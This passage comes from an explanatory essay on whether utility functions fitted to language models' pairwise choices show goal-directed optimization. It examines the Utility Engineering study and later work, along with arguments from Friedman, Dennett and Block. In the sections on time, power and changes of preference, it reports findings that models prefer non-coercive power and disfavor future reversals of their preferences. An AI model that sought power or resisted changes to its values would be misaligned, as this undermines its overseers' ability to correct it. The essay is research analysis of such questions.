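# Does a Utility Function That Predicts an Agent's Choices Show That the Agent Pursues Goals?

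## What it means to fit a utility function to choices

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and psychologists have long estimated these numbers from people's choices, and more recently AI researchers have done the same with language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. The estimates often predict new choices well, but people disagree about why. The agent may be pursuing goals, or something simpler may produce the same pattern of choices.

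For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a language model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the two options, in case the model favoured whichever came first. From the tallies they computed a score for every outcome.

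Suppose the table gives the kayak a utility of 0.3 and the fall in poverty 2.1. The table then predicts that the model will pick the fall in poverty, even if nobody has yet asked the model to compare the two. Over thousands of questions, such predictions are right far more often than chance.

### Preferences and rankings

"Preference" has two meanings in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word for an agent's subjective evaluation of X as better than Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental part and defining preference by choice, so that preferring X to Y just means choosing X over Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists still think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. A few thousand multiple-choice answers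 from a language model are enough to establish preferences on Samuelson's definition, but on the philosophers' definition they are evidence about whether the model makes judgments that explain its answers.

Experimenters mostly start from the choice-based sense, which assumes nothing about what goes on inside the agent. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) look for stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. Their data are revealed preferences because the model has to carry out the task it picks. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, where the model names the outcome it prefers but doesn't receive it.

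Numbers can match a set of preferences only if the preferences are transitive, meaning that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Ordinary preferences can fail this condition. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 for its nicer red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its nicer green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its nicer blue ball, with everything else equal. No three numbers can reproduce these preferences, because the number for box 1 would have to be larger than itself.

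The preferences also have to be complete, meaning that the agent can compare every pair of options. By a standard theorem, a utility function that matches preferences over a finite set of options exists exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. Such preferences put the options in order, perhaps with ties, and the utility function assigns numbers that follow that order. With three options and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of answers to the three pairwise questions, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. At this stage the numbers represent only the order, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300.

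The experiments nearly guarantee completeness because the agent must pick one of two options. Even someone who has no view on whether losing the pyramids of Giza is worse than losing the giant panda must give an answer. A language model can still avoid choosing by refusing or by replying with something other than a letter. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, this can be measured. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts a model's choices as perfectly complete when all of that probability falls on the permitted labels. If the model is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option, each label should get half. Swapping the order of the options guards against such a bias, but a model that always answers "A" will then choose each outcome half the time, so its tallies will look the same as those of an indifferent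 model.

### The Thurstonian formula

A real agent asked the same question ten times may also choose one option seven times and the other three, and a ranking alone can't express that split. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered people who compare handwriting specimens in pairs and judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He treated the apparent quality of each specimen as varying around a typical value, with the variation following a bell curve.

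Mazeika and colleagues use a simple version of this, a Thurstonian model. Each outcome x has a utility with its own mean μx and variance σx², and the fluctuations of any two outcomes are independent. The probability that the agent picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The formula follows from a simple picture. On each occasion, draw one momentary utility for x and one for y, and let the higher draw win. The difference between two independent bell curves is itself a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The outcome x wins whenever that difference is above zero.

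If x's mean is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, the denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the agent should pick x about 84% of the time. If both variances rise to 2, the denominator becomes 2, and Φ(0.5) is only about 0.69. The agent then picks x less reliably, even though the means are as far apart as before. If the means are equal, the probability is 50% whatever the variances.

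If another outcome z has a mean 1 below that of y, again with variances of 0.5, the agent should pick y over z about 84% of the time. The means of x and z then differ by 2, and Φ(2) is about 0.98. A researcher who estimated these utilities without ever asking the agent to choose between x and z can therefore predict that it should pick x about 98% of the time.

The model can also summarize choices among many outcomes with relatively few numbers. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs. The model gives each outcome a mean and a variance, and the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, which leaves 998 free numbers to account for all the pairs. Fitting the model doesn't require asking about every pair. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs, fit the model, and then concentrate on pairs whose estimated means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons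 so far.

To check a fit, researchers set some choices aside, estimate the utilities from the rest, and measure the held-out accuracy, which is the share of the set-aside choices that the utilities predict correctly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a fit only if its held-out accuracy was at least 85%, and got 94.4% on average across seven language models and four kinds of outcome. The formula gives probabilities, but Mazeika and colleagues convert them to A or B labels before scoring, so a forecast of 51% counts the same as a forecast of 98% if both favor the correct option.

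Researchers can also use held-out choices to choose between two descriptions of the same agent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two such descriptions. The first estimates both the agent's preferences and how imperfectly the agent acts on them, while the second assumes that the agent acts perfectly on the preferences the researchers intended. The first generally predicts held-out choices better.

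None of this settles what the fitted numbers represent. Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct" and said readers could think of the process behind a judgment as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, since his law didn't depend on it. He also applied the law to people who lift cylinders and report which is heavier. Their reports can give a very orderly scale, with high numbers for heavy cylinders, but this doesn't show that they want heavy cylinders.

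### Representation, ranking and optimization

The cylinder case shows that "the agent has a utility function" can mean at least three things.

On the weakest interpretation, fitting a utility function to choices means describing their pattern by assigning numbers to the options so that the agent picks the one with the higher number. This can be impossible for a fixed set of A-or-B questions, as with the ornaments. But AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that history above every other. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and deny that representation theorems can establish what an agent's utilities are.

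A stronger claim is that the agent stably ranks the options. The ranking must be a lasting feature of the agent, so that the agent gives the same order when someone repeats or rewords the question. The person lifting cylinders meets this standard, and so would a clerk who files documents by date.

The strongest claim is that the agent selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, and would select different ones if those outcomes changed. Only this claim describes goal-directed optimization. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. The paper's counterexample is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

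They also describe a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the opposite side with probability 0.25. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse with a fixed habit of turning right would both go right, so a record of their turns would not distinguish them. But suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, and both mice learn of the change. Going right now gets the cheese with probability 0.30, and going left with probability 0.70. The mouse that wants cheese starts going left, while the mouse with the habit keeps going right.

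### From prediction to optimization

The argument that a good fit reveals a goal-pursuing agent has to get from the letters A and B to something like the mouse that wants cheese. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Utilities fitted to some of an agent's choices accurately predict other choices, which the researchers left out of the fitting.
2. If they do, the agent stably ranks the outcomes.
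3. If an agent stably ranks a wide variety of outcomes, the reason is that it values some of them more than others, and its choices come from that valuing.
4. An agent whose choices come from valuing outcomes will, when it can affect those outcomes, select its actions because of what it expects them to bring about.
5. So the agent engages in goal-directed optimization of something close to the fitted utility function.

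Mazeika and colleagues accept much of this chain of inferences, but not all of it. They describe the fitted utilities as an emerging value system that guides the model's actions, and they offer further experiments in support. They are more careful about goal-directed behaviour, saying only that such a value system could lead to it.

Premise 3, which moves from ranking to valuing, has a respectable philosophical defence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns that idea into a formal measure, on which behaviour is directed at a utility function to the extent that it is well predicted by the hypothesis that the system is optimizing that function. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a related view, interpretationism, in *Are Language Models More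 Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). On this view, a system has desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. They stress that the view lets very simple creatures have desires and requires no consciousness.

For an interpretationist, there may be no further fact about valuing to discover once the explanation works. Someone who thinks of preferences as inner judgments that cause choices will ask for evidence about the cause. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that even the Dennett-style measure is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect. Answering "B" to a hypothetical question about global poverty does not affect global poverty, so the argument needs premise 4 under either philosophy.

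The maximizer reading accepts the conclusion: the fit succeeds because the agent optimizes something like the fitted utility. There are three main alternatives.

According to the heuristic reading, the agent applies a simple, stable rule to features of the options, such as "pick the one that saves more lives", and the fitted numbers summarize that rule. According to the imitation reading, the ranking comes from people, who mostly write about falling poverty as better news than a free kayak, and a model trained on their writing reproduces the pattern. Mazeika and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call "parroting", and argue that their results go beyond it. On either reading, the agent can have a stable ranking that doesn't come from valuing outcomes.

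The worry about shallow consistency is that a model's answers may be perfectly consistent within one question format but not extend to other formats or to action. Zhou and Ackerman similarly argue that pairwise questions establish how a model ranks outcomes but leave open whether the preferred outcome motivates it to do anything.

These readings can be partly true together because they concern different things: what the agent computes, where the pattern came from, and how far it extends. A language model might have learned a rule about saving lives from human text and apply it only when someone asks an A-or-B question. All three alternatives would then be right. Imitation also doesn't rule out real goals, since people pick up many of their ambitions from those around them and then pursue them in earnest.

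## Choice experiments on language models

The strongest experimental case for the maximizer reading comes from a study that Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025 and revised later that year for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Most of their text is cautious about goal-directed behaviour, but in a diagram near the front of the conference version they write that "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization". Mazeika's research group, the Center for AI Safety, says in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* that the preferences of larger models have properties associated with goal-directed decision-making.

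The researchers tested 18 models with publicly available weights and 5 proprietary ones. They ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. An appendix lists 28 public models, so the set may have varied between experiments. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are old by now. The researchers describe most of their results as trends with scale, but they plot them against each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rather than its size.

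### How coherent the answers are

Mazeika and colleagues asked each model to choose between the outcomes in 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, or roughly 7%. They collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order of presentation, which comes to about 179,000 answers per model. They picked the first batch of pairs at random, then favoured pairs whose ranking was still in doubt.

The test used other pairs, drawn at random, and choices between random pairs are easier to predict. Two outcomes drawn at random from a ranking of 500 are 167 places apart on average, so a fitted utility function that gets only the rough order right will still predict most of the choices between them.

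For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on a simulated agent that flips a coin for every answer. "Average confidence" here means the share of a pair's 20 answers that go to the outcome chosen more often.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin-flipping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

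The last row converts the logarithms that Mazeika and colleagues report. They also write that cycles fall below 1% for the largest models. That doesn't match their number for GPT-4o, so the 1% presumably refers to other models. The coin-flipper's 33% is higher than the expected 25% (two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic), perhaps because of how the calculation handles ties.

Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, went with higher held-out accuracy (a correlation of 0.76), higher average confidence (0.87) and rarer cycles (−0.79). These correlations fit the idea that models develop values as they become more capable. They also fit the idea that weak models have much the same leanings as strong ones but express them with more noise. A model that has trouble reading the options and answering with the right letter will do badly on both the exam and the preference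 questions.

The comparison with coin-flipping rules out little besides noise, since the clerk who files documents by date would also score close to 100%. In an appendix to the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues write that, for language models that are not agents, the method tests whether their outputs "can be rationalized by any coherent U", where U is a utility function. This is a claim about representation. The held-out test also shows that the ranking is stable enough to predict new answers in the same format.

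The basic finding has held up on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman's 2026 fits averaged 94% accuracy, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved (an average rank correlation of 0.9998). *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used every possible pair of its 144 scenarios, so it didn't have to choose which pairs to ask about. Collecting ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs took 102,960 queries, run in December 2025. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* used a similar method to revisit how models trade off the lives of different groups. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fits utilities for 50 outcomes separately in each of several deployment contexts, to test whether the ranking stays the same.

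The method was still in use in October 2026. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies it to 500 items with 12,500 comparisons, and simplifies the Thurstonian formula by giving every item a variance of 1. This leaves only one number per item to estimate, but the formula can't represent a model whose choices are less consistent for some items than for others of similar utility.

A good fit on newer models supports the first two premises of the argument, that the utilities predict the model's choices and that the model stably ranks the outcomes. The maximizer reading also requires a different kind of evidence, and Mazeika and colleagues offer three main pieces.

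### Lotteries

A ranking carries no information about how much better one outcome is than another. To bring in amounts, Mazeika and colleagues asked about lotteries, which are gambles such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". They estimated a lottery's utility by letting it compete in the A-or-B questions like any other option. Then they compared this utility with the average utility of the lottery's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery with two outcomes, the two should satisfy

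U(lottery) = p × U(first outcome) + (1 − p) × U(second outcome)

where p is the probability of the first outcome. Decision theorists call an agent whose choices fit this rule an expected utility maximizer.

Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $100 has a utility of 1, and a coffee mug has a utility of 0.7. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether the agent should trade the mug for a coin flip between $0 and $100. The formula gives the coin flip a utility of 0.5, so the agent should keep the mug. If the mug's utility were 0.3, the agent should take the coin flip.

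The error, the average distance between the two sides of the formula, tended to be smaller in models with higher exam scores (a correlation of −0.87). The errors in the graph range from roughly 1.0 down to roughly 0.3, and the researchers say elsewhere that their fitted utilities range from about −3 to 3.

This result adds information beyond the fit. In the Thurstonian model, the distance between two outcomes depends on how consistently the agent chooses one over the other. That procedure doesn't force the same distances to appear in choices involving risk. A language model could rank guaranteed outcomes perfectly and still treat every gamble as worthless.

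But an agent can do fairly well on this test without maximizing anything. If it placed each 50-50 lottery at a random point between two outcomes 1 unit apart, its average error would be only 0.25. Mazeika and colleagues don't report what a rule like this would score on their lotteries, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from weighing probabilities properly. An agent can also calculate an average without wanting what it is averaging. Thurstone's cylinder-lifters could work out that a coin flip between a 100-gram and a 200-gram cylinder averages 150 grams, and place it correctly in their ranking of weights.

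The researchers partly addressed this worry by also asking about events with no stated odds, to see whether models do more than plug numbers into a formula. In their example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" roughly equaled the average utility across the individual candidates. The error again fell as exam scores rose, though the correlation was weaker (−0.68). They conclude that models take the underlying events into account.

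The election example has a simpler explanation, however. If a model scores candidates mostly by party, all the Democrats get about the same score. Any weighted average of those scores will then match the score for "a Democrat wins", even if the model's estimates of each candidate's chances are badly wrong. A harder test would use an event whose possible outcomes differ a lot in utility, because errors in the probabilities would then change the average.

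### Two-step processes

A maximizer should value some things only for what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this with 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and he ends up either promoted with a higher salary or burnt out and no longer at the company. His chance of promotion is 70% if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't.

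If the starting situations matter only because of the endings, their utilities should be weighted averages. Write G for the utility of the good ending and B for the utility of the bad one:

U(works hard) = 0.7G + 0.3B

U(does not work) = 0.2G + 0.8B

If G = 1 and B = −1, working hard should have a utility of 0.4 and not working a utility of −0.6. For any G and B, the gap between these two utilities has to be half the gap between G and B, because 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

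The researchers took a model's fitted utilities for the four situations, looked for the values at the endings that best satisfied the equations, and recorded the remaining error. Models with higher exam scores tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers suggest this points to "the emergence of goal-directed planning".

As a control, they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made a promotion less likely. The downward trend disappeared (the correlation was 0.13), and they report much higher errors. But the ranges in the two graphs overlap, at roughly 0.1 to 0.6 with realistic probabilities and 0.15 to 0.5 with unrealistic ones, so the difference probably comes mostly from the more capable models.

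Mazeika and colleagues don't say in either version of the paper whether the models ever saw the unrealistic probabilities, so it is unclear what the control shows.

Suppose the researchers reversed the probabilities only in the equations, and the models never saw the reversed values. The models' utilities would then be the same as before, with hard work above not working. The altered equations would fit badly, because they require hard work to rank below not working whenever promotion is better than burnout. That would show the original fit wasn't trivial, since the utilities match realistic probabilities better than reversed ones. The imitation reading predicts the same result. People often praise hard work and write about it together with success, so a model that absorbed those associations would score hard work closer to promotion than to burnout without working out what hard work leads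 to.

If the questions instead told the models that hard work lowers the chance of promotion, a model that values hard work only as a route to promotion should stop valuing it. Its new utilities should fit the new equations about as well as the old utilities fitted the old ones. A high error would mean that the models kept rating hard work highly after it had stopped helping with promotion, like the mouse that keeps turning right after the cheese has moved. That would be evidence against the maximizer reading, unless the models didn't believe the probabilities they were given.

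Mazeika and colleagues present the control as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end. They probably changed only the equations, because their interpretation makes no sense otherwise. If so, the control did not test whether a model values an option differently when the option's consequences change.

### Time, power and changes of preference

Three smaller studies in the same paper also bear on the maximizer reading, and they don't all favour it.

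In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They used the answers to work out how fast money lost value for each model as the delay grew. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. An exponential curve, on which money loses the same proportion of its value every month, fitted them poorly. More capable models tended to fit a hyperbolic curve better.

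Agents that discount hyperbolically can change their minds as time passes. Suppose a sum is worth 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value after a delay of t months, and the agent can have $1,000 now or $1,500 in six months. The later sum is worth 1,500/1.6, or about $938, so the agent takes the $1,000. If both payments move a year further away, they are worth about $455 and $536, and the agent prefers to wait for the $1,500. A year later, it will reverse that decision and take the $1,000. An agent that maximized one fixed utility function over time would not do this. As the researchers point out, people also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the imitation reading can easily explain the result.

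The evidence on power is mixed. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a maximizer should tend to prefer outcomes that give it more. The researchers labelled each outcome by how much personal power it would give an AI. Models moderately preferred non-coercive power, but the strength of this preference had no clear correlation with exam score (0.12). More capable models liked coercive power less (−0.64).

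The result on changes of preference gives more support to the maximizer reading. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes in which the model preferred one, and wrote a new outcome describing a future in which that preference had reversed. More capable models showed a stronger preference against the larger reversals. A maximizer would have a reason for this, since its future self would be working against what it wants now. However, a model that scores descriptions by how bad they sound would produce the same pattern, because coming to prefer an asteroid strike to a horse sounds worse than coming to prefer a kayak to a horse. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

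### Free-form answers

The evidence closest to behaviour comes from open questions, which the model answers without choosing between options labelled A and B. Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. They then counted how often the model named the option for which they had estimated the highest utility. This share was higher for models with higher exam scores (a correlation of 0.87) and passed 60% for the largest models.

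The result matters because utilities fitted to a model's A-or-B answers also help predict which painting it names. They would be no help if the model's answers were orderly only when it had to reply with a single letter.

The 60% is hard to judge without knowing how often a random answer would match, and the researchers give neither that rate nor the number of questions or options. Random answers would match half the time with two options per question, which would make 60% unimpressive, but only 10% of the time with ten options. There were probably more than two, because the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.6%, which would be worse than guessing between two.

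Random guessing is too weak a baseline. A model that always favours the most famous painting would name it in its open answer, pick it over every other painting in the A-or-B questions, and get a perfect score. A more informative comparison, which Mazeika and colleagues do not report, would use one model's utilities to predict another model's open answers. The utilities of capable models resemble each other closely, so the other model's utilities might predict the answers almost as well as the model's own. If so, the score would mostly reflect shared knowledge about which paintings people admire.

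The scoring also gives no credit for naming the second-best painting, even if the top two are almost tied. When utilities are estimated from a limited number of answers, an agent that really did choose what it valued most could still score well below 100%.

The researchers also report that Llama's score fell only from 36.6% to 30.0% when they retrained it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and they suggest that the model still uses its utilities. Without a chance rate for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the model used its utilities before the retraining.

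### Does naming a painting count as an action?

Soon after the paper came out, readers argued online with its first author about whether this experiment shows utility maximization. The critics said the experiment compares two ways of asking a model what it prefers and finds that the answers mostly agree. They understood utility maximization to mean acting to bring about the outcomes one values. One critic pointed out that no painting is going to burn, and that people talk very differently about a hypothetical fire and a real one. A language model can probably tell which kind of conversation it is in. The critics wanted evidence that models' actions match the utilities from the A-or-B questions in a variety of settings where their choices have at least slightly real consequences.

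The first author replied that the experiment does test whether models take utility-maximizing actions, if free-form responses count as actions. On this view, a language model effectively acts by saying something. The first author also denied that a model must believe a scenario is real before anyone can study its decisions, and called the experiment a valid initial analysis of whether AI systems use internal utilities to decide. A reader who agreed added that the only way to make a language model act is to ask it which action to take.

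The reply is right that text can be action. A model that controls a computer does so by writing commands, and those commands can delete files or send emails. But naming a painting in answer to a hypothetical question doesn't affect the painting, just as answering "B" doesn't affect global poverty. If the model is aiming at anything, it could just as well be something it does affect, such as giving the user a sensible answer.

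Each A-or-B question presents two observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. This is closer to asking which of two pieces of news the model would rather hear than to asking it to bring one about. Mazeika and colleagues note as a limitation that the answers depend on what the model already believes, so a model that believes cancer has been cured may give that observation a low utility. A person could rank headlines firmly and consistently without doing anything to make the good ones come true.

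## Theory: when accurate prediction counts as evidence of a goal

A utility function would still fit a person's choices very well if all they did was rank headlines. How much a good fit tells us about goals depends on how often it occurs in agents with goals compared with agents without them.

### What a good fit rules out

The easiest rival to dismiss is chance. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin for every pair of options. With three options, it still produces a ranking three times out of four. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and so 2^45 (about 35 trillion) equally likely sets of answers. Each ordering of the ten options matches exactly one of those sets, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. The chance of a perfect ranking is therefore

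10!/2^45 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. On average, 30 of the 120 possible groups of three would form cycles.

Held-out answers are just as hard to predict by luck. If an agent tosses a coin to answer each of 100 new questions, the chance that 92 or more of its answers match a fitted utility function's predictions is less than one in a quintillion. A good fit is also evidence that the agent doesn't reshuffle its preferences between questions.

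Odds like these are easy to overrate, because a utility function can predict choices far better than a coin flip and still not predict them well enough to be useful. In *Testability and Approximation*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1963) complained that statisticians had taken over the word "significant" to mean unlikely to have arisen by chance. He thought that when we test an idealized theory, it matters far more whether reality comes close enough to the theory for our purposes.

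### What a good fit leaves open

Most people who doubt the maximizer reading don't think the answers are random. They think that something orderly, but without goals, produces them. Suppose that before seeing any data we give the maximizer reading a probability of 20% and a stable rule the other 80%. Suppose also that a maximizer would yield a good fit with probability 0.95 and a stable rule would do so with probability 0.90. These numbers are only for illustration. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the maximizer reading after we see a good fit is

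(0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.19/0.91 ≈ 0.21

The fit raises the probability that the agent is a maximizer only from 20% to 21%, because the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.90, is about 1.06. Raising it from 20% to 50% would take evidence with a ratio of 4, such as a result that 80% of maximizers but only 20% of stable rules would produce.

Asking more questions of the same kind adds little evidence. If a rule gives orderly answers to the first 5,000 pairs, it will almost certainly give orderly answers to the next 5,000, so we can't multiply by the same ratio again for each new batch.

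The same fit will have a much bigger effect on someone who expected noise. Suppose this person starts with 50% on coin tosses, 30% on a stable rule and 20% on a maximizer. A good fit nearly eliminates coin tosses, so the maximizer rises to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.27), or about 41%, and the rule rises to 59%. The rule was 1.5 times as likely as the maximizer before the fit, and it is still 1.4 times as likely afterward. Someone who thought a chatbot's preferences were random text should therefore conclude from a good fit that they are probably not random, but should barely change their view of whether a maximizer is more likely than a rule.

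A defender of the maximizer reading could object that 0.90 is too high. The outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study range from kayaks to global poverty, and a rule about saving lives doesn't help choose between a kayak and a coffee mug. If only 30% of stable rules could rank such a mixture, the same calculation would give the maximizer reading a probability of 44%. The result therefore depends heavily on how easily something without goals can rank very different outcomes. I would not put the figure as low as 30%, because a stable rule such as "pick whatever most people would call better news" can apply to both kayaks and poverty.

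### The case for stopping at prediction

Some economists would say that this comparison misses the point, because a theory only has to predict. Milton Friedman (1953) gives the classic defence of this view in *Essays in Positive Economics*. His example is an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict very well by supposing that he knows the relevant formulas, judges every angle accurately by eye and calculates almost instantly. Nobody believes he does all this, but we trust the predictions because a player who didn't somehow reach nearly the same result wouldn't be an expert. Similarly, firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximize their expected returns, because those that stray too far from the maximum tend to go out of business.

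This argument lets people use a fitted utility function without settling what produces the choices, but it doesn't support the claim that the agent is actually maximizing utility. In another of Friedman's examples, the leaves on a tree are spaced as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as it could get and knew the physics of light. He claims only that the leaves end up where they would if this were true, and the likely explanation is that leaves grow better where there is more sun.

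Years of practice also push the billiard player towards optimal behaviour, and the threat of bankruptcy does the same for the firm. The nearest equivalent for a language model is training, which favours predicting text and giving answers that people rate highly. By the same reasoning, the model should behave as if it were maximizing those things. This reasoning gives no grounds to expect the model to behave as if it were minimizing global poverty, because training doesn't weed out models that fail to reduce it.

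Economists still disagree about how far Friedman himself thought only predictions matter. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, reads him as a realist about causes. Whatever he believed, the view people usually take from the essay has lasted, and two replies to it apply directly to utility fits.

Simon split the theory of the firm into three claims: businesspeople want to maximize profits, they can work out how to do it, and prices and quantities settle at the levels that maximize profits. On Friedman's view, the theory can stand even if the first two are false, as long as the third is true. Simon objected that nobody had observed the third, since a researcher is no better than a firm at finding the optimum. Researchers did have evidence about whether businesspeople can do the calculations, and most of it suggested that they can't. He also agreed with two other speakers that the truth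 of the third claim can't support the first two, or any prediction that depends on them. Likewise, correct forecasts of a model's A-or-B answers don't support the claim that it wants the outcomes, or any forecast of its actions that relies on its wanting them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, compares Friedman's reasoning to a bad argument about used cars: because a good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, a road test is the only way to judge one, and opening the hood is pointless. The argument fails because a road test samples only a small part of the car's performance, and the buyer also cares about the rest. A buyer who could easily check how the car would run for the rest of its life would have no reason to hire a mechanic. In practice, a mechanic is most useful when the car breaks down or the owner wants to drive it in new conditions.

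Hausman grants that inspecting a car matters less when it has a long record, and that some faults don't matter, like a broken air conditioner in Alaska. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict a chatbot's answers to more A-or-B questions can use the utilities and ignore the mechanism. But predicting what the same model will do with control of a company's email account means predicting its behavior under new conditions, where a model that maximizes utility could behave very differently from one that follows a rule for picking letters. Even Friedman accepted that successful predictions about one class of phenomena justify confidence about another only to the extent that the two are closely related.

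### The claim that prediction is enough for desire

Friedman considers the question about inner states unimportant if the predictions are good, whereas Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that good predictions settle it. His method, the intentional stance, treats a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett says that if this method reliably predicts a large amount of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires.

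Dennett considers the objection that, if accurate prediction is evidence of goals, anything would qualify as having them, even the lectern in his lecture room. We can correctly predict that the lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. He rules the lectern out because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match. A fitted utility function with high held-out accuracy passes this test, because its predictions tell us something new.

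Another argument in the same essay makes the fit look like weaker evidence of a goal. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by tracking particles, without considering beliefs or desires. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in much the same way to all of them. These movements all serve the same desire. If a model wanted less poverty, we should likewise expect to find many different actions with that aim. An A-or-B experiment records only one kind of action, naming a letter.

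He makes a similar point about thermostats. If we attached a room thermostat to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed instead, with no change inside. It has so few connections to the world that there is little reason to say its states are about heat, or that it wants the room to be warm. If it had several ways to sense the temperature, and could buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping, it would suit fewer other jobs. A utility estimated from letters is about as ambiguous as the simple thermostat's states. The model would choose the same letters whether the number 2.1 next to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" measured how much it wants that outcome, how good it expects people to find it, or how pleasant the sentence sounds.

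### Lookup tables

Also in 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaviour isn't enough for a mind. Programmers write down and store every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone speaks to the machine, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers could, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

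A similar machine for A-or-B questions would be easy to build. For 500 outcomes, it would need a table with one letter for each of the 124,750 pairs, which would take less space than a typical photograph. If a programmer filled in the table from a ranking, a fitted utility function would predict held-out answers perfectly, but nobody would think the table had goals.

Someone who sides with Dennett can reply that Block's machine could never exist. Dennett points out that small additions to what a system can handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, so brains can't work by listing every case and must rely on compact principles. Even a lookup table of ten-step plans with ten options at each step would need ten billion entries. So if a real system behaves sensibly across a huge range of situations, we can be confident that it isn't a lookup table.

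That reply is good where the behaviour is varied, but it doesn't help with A-or-B questions about 500 outcomes, where the table is tiny. Language models don't store the answers, since they can compare outcomes that researchers have only just written. But to do this, they only need a way to score each sentence and compare two scores.

### Whether preferences are real states

In economics, the dispute is about what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons and electromagnetic fields. They oppose behaviourism, which treats talk of preferences and beliefs as a way of redescribing what people do. They also reject the more radical view that economists should explain behaviour in terms of brain processes.

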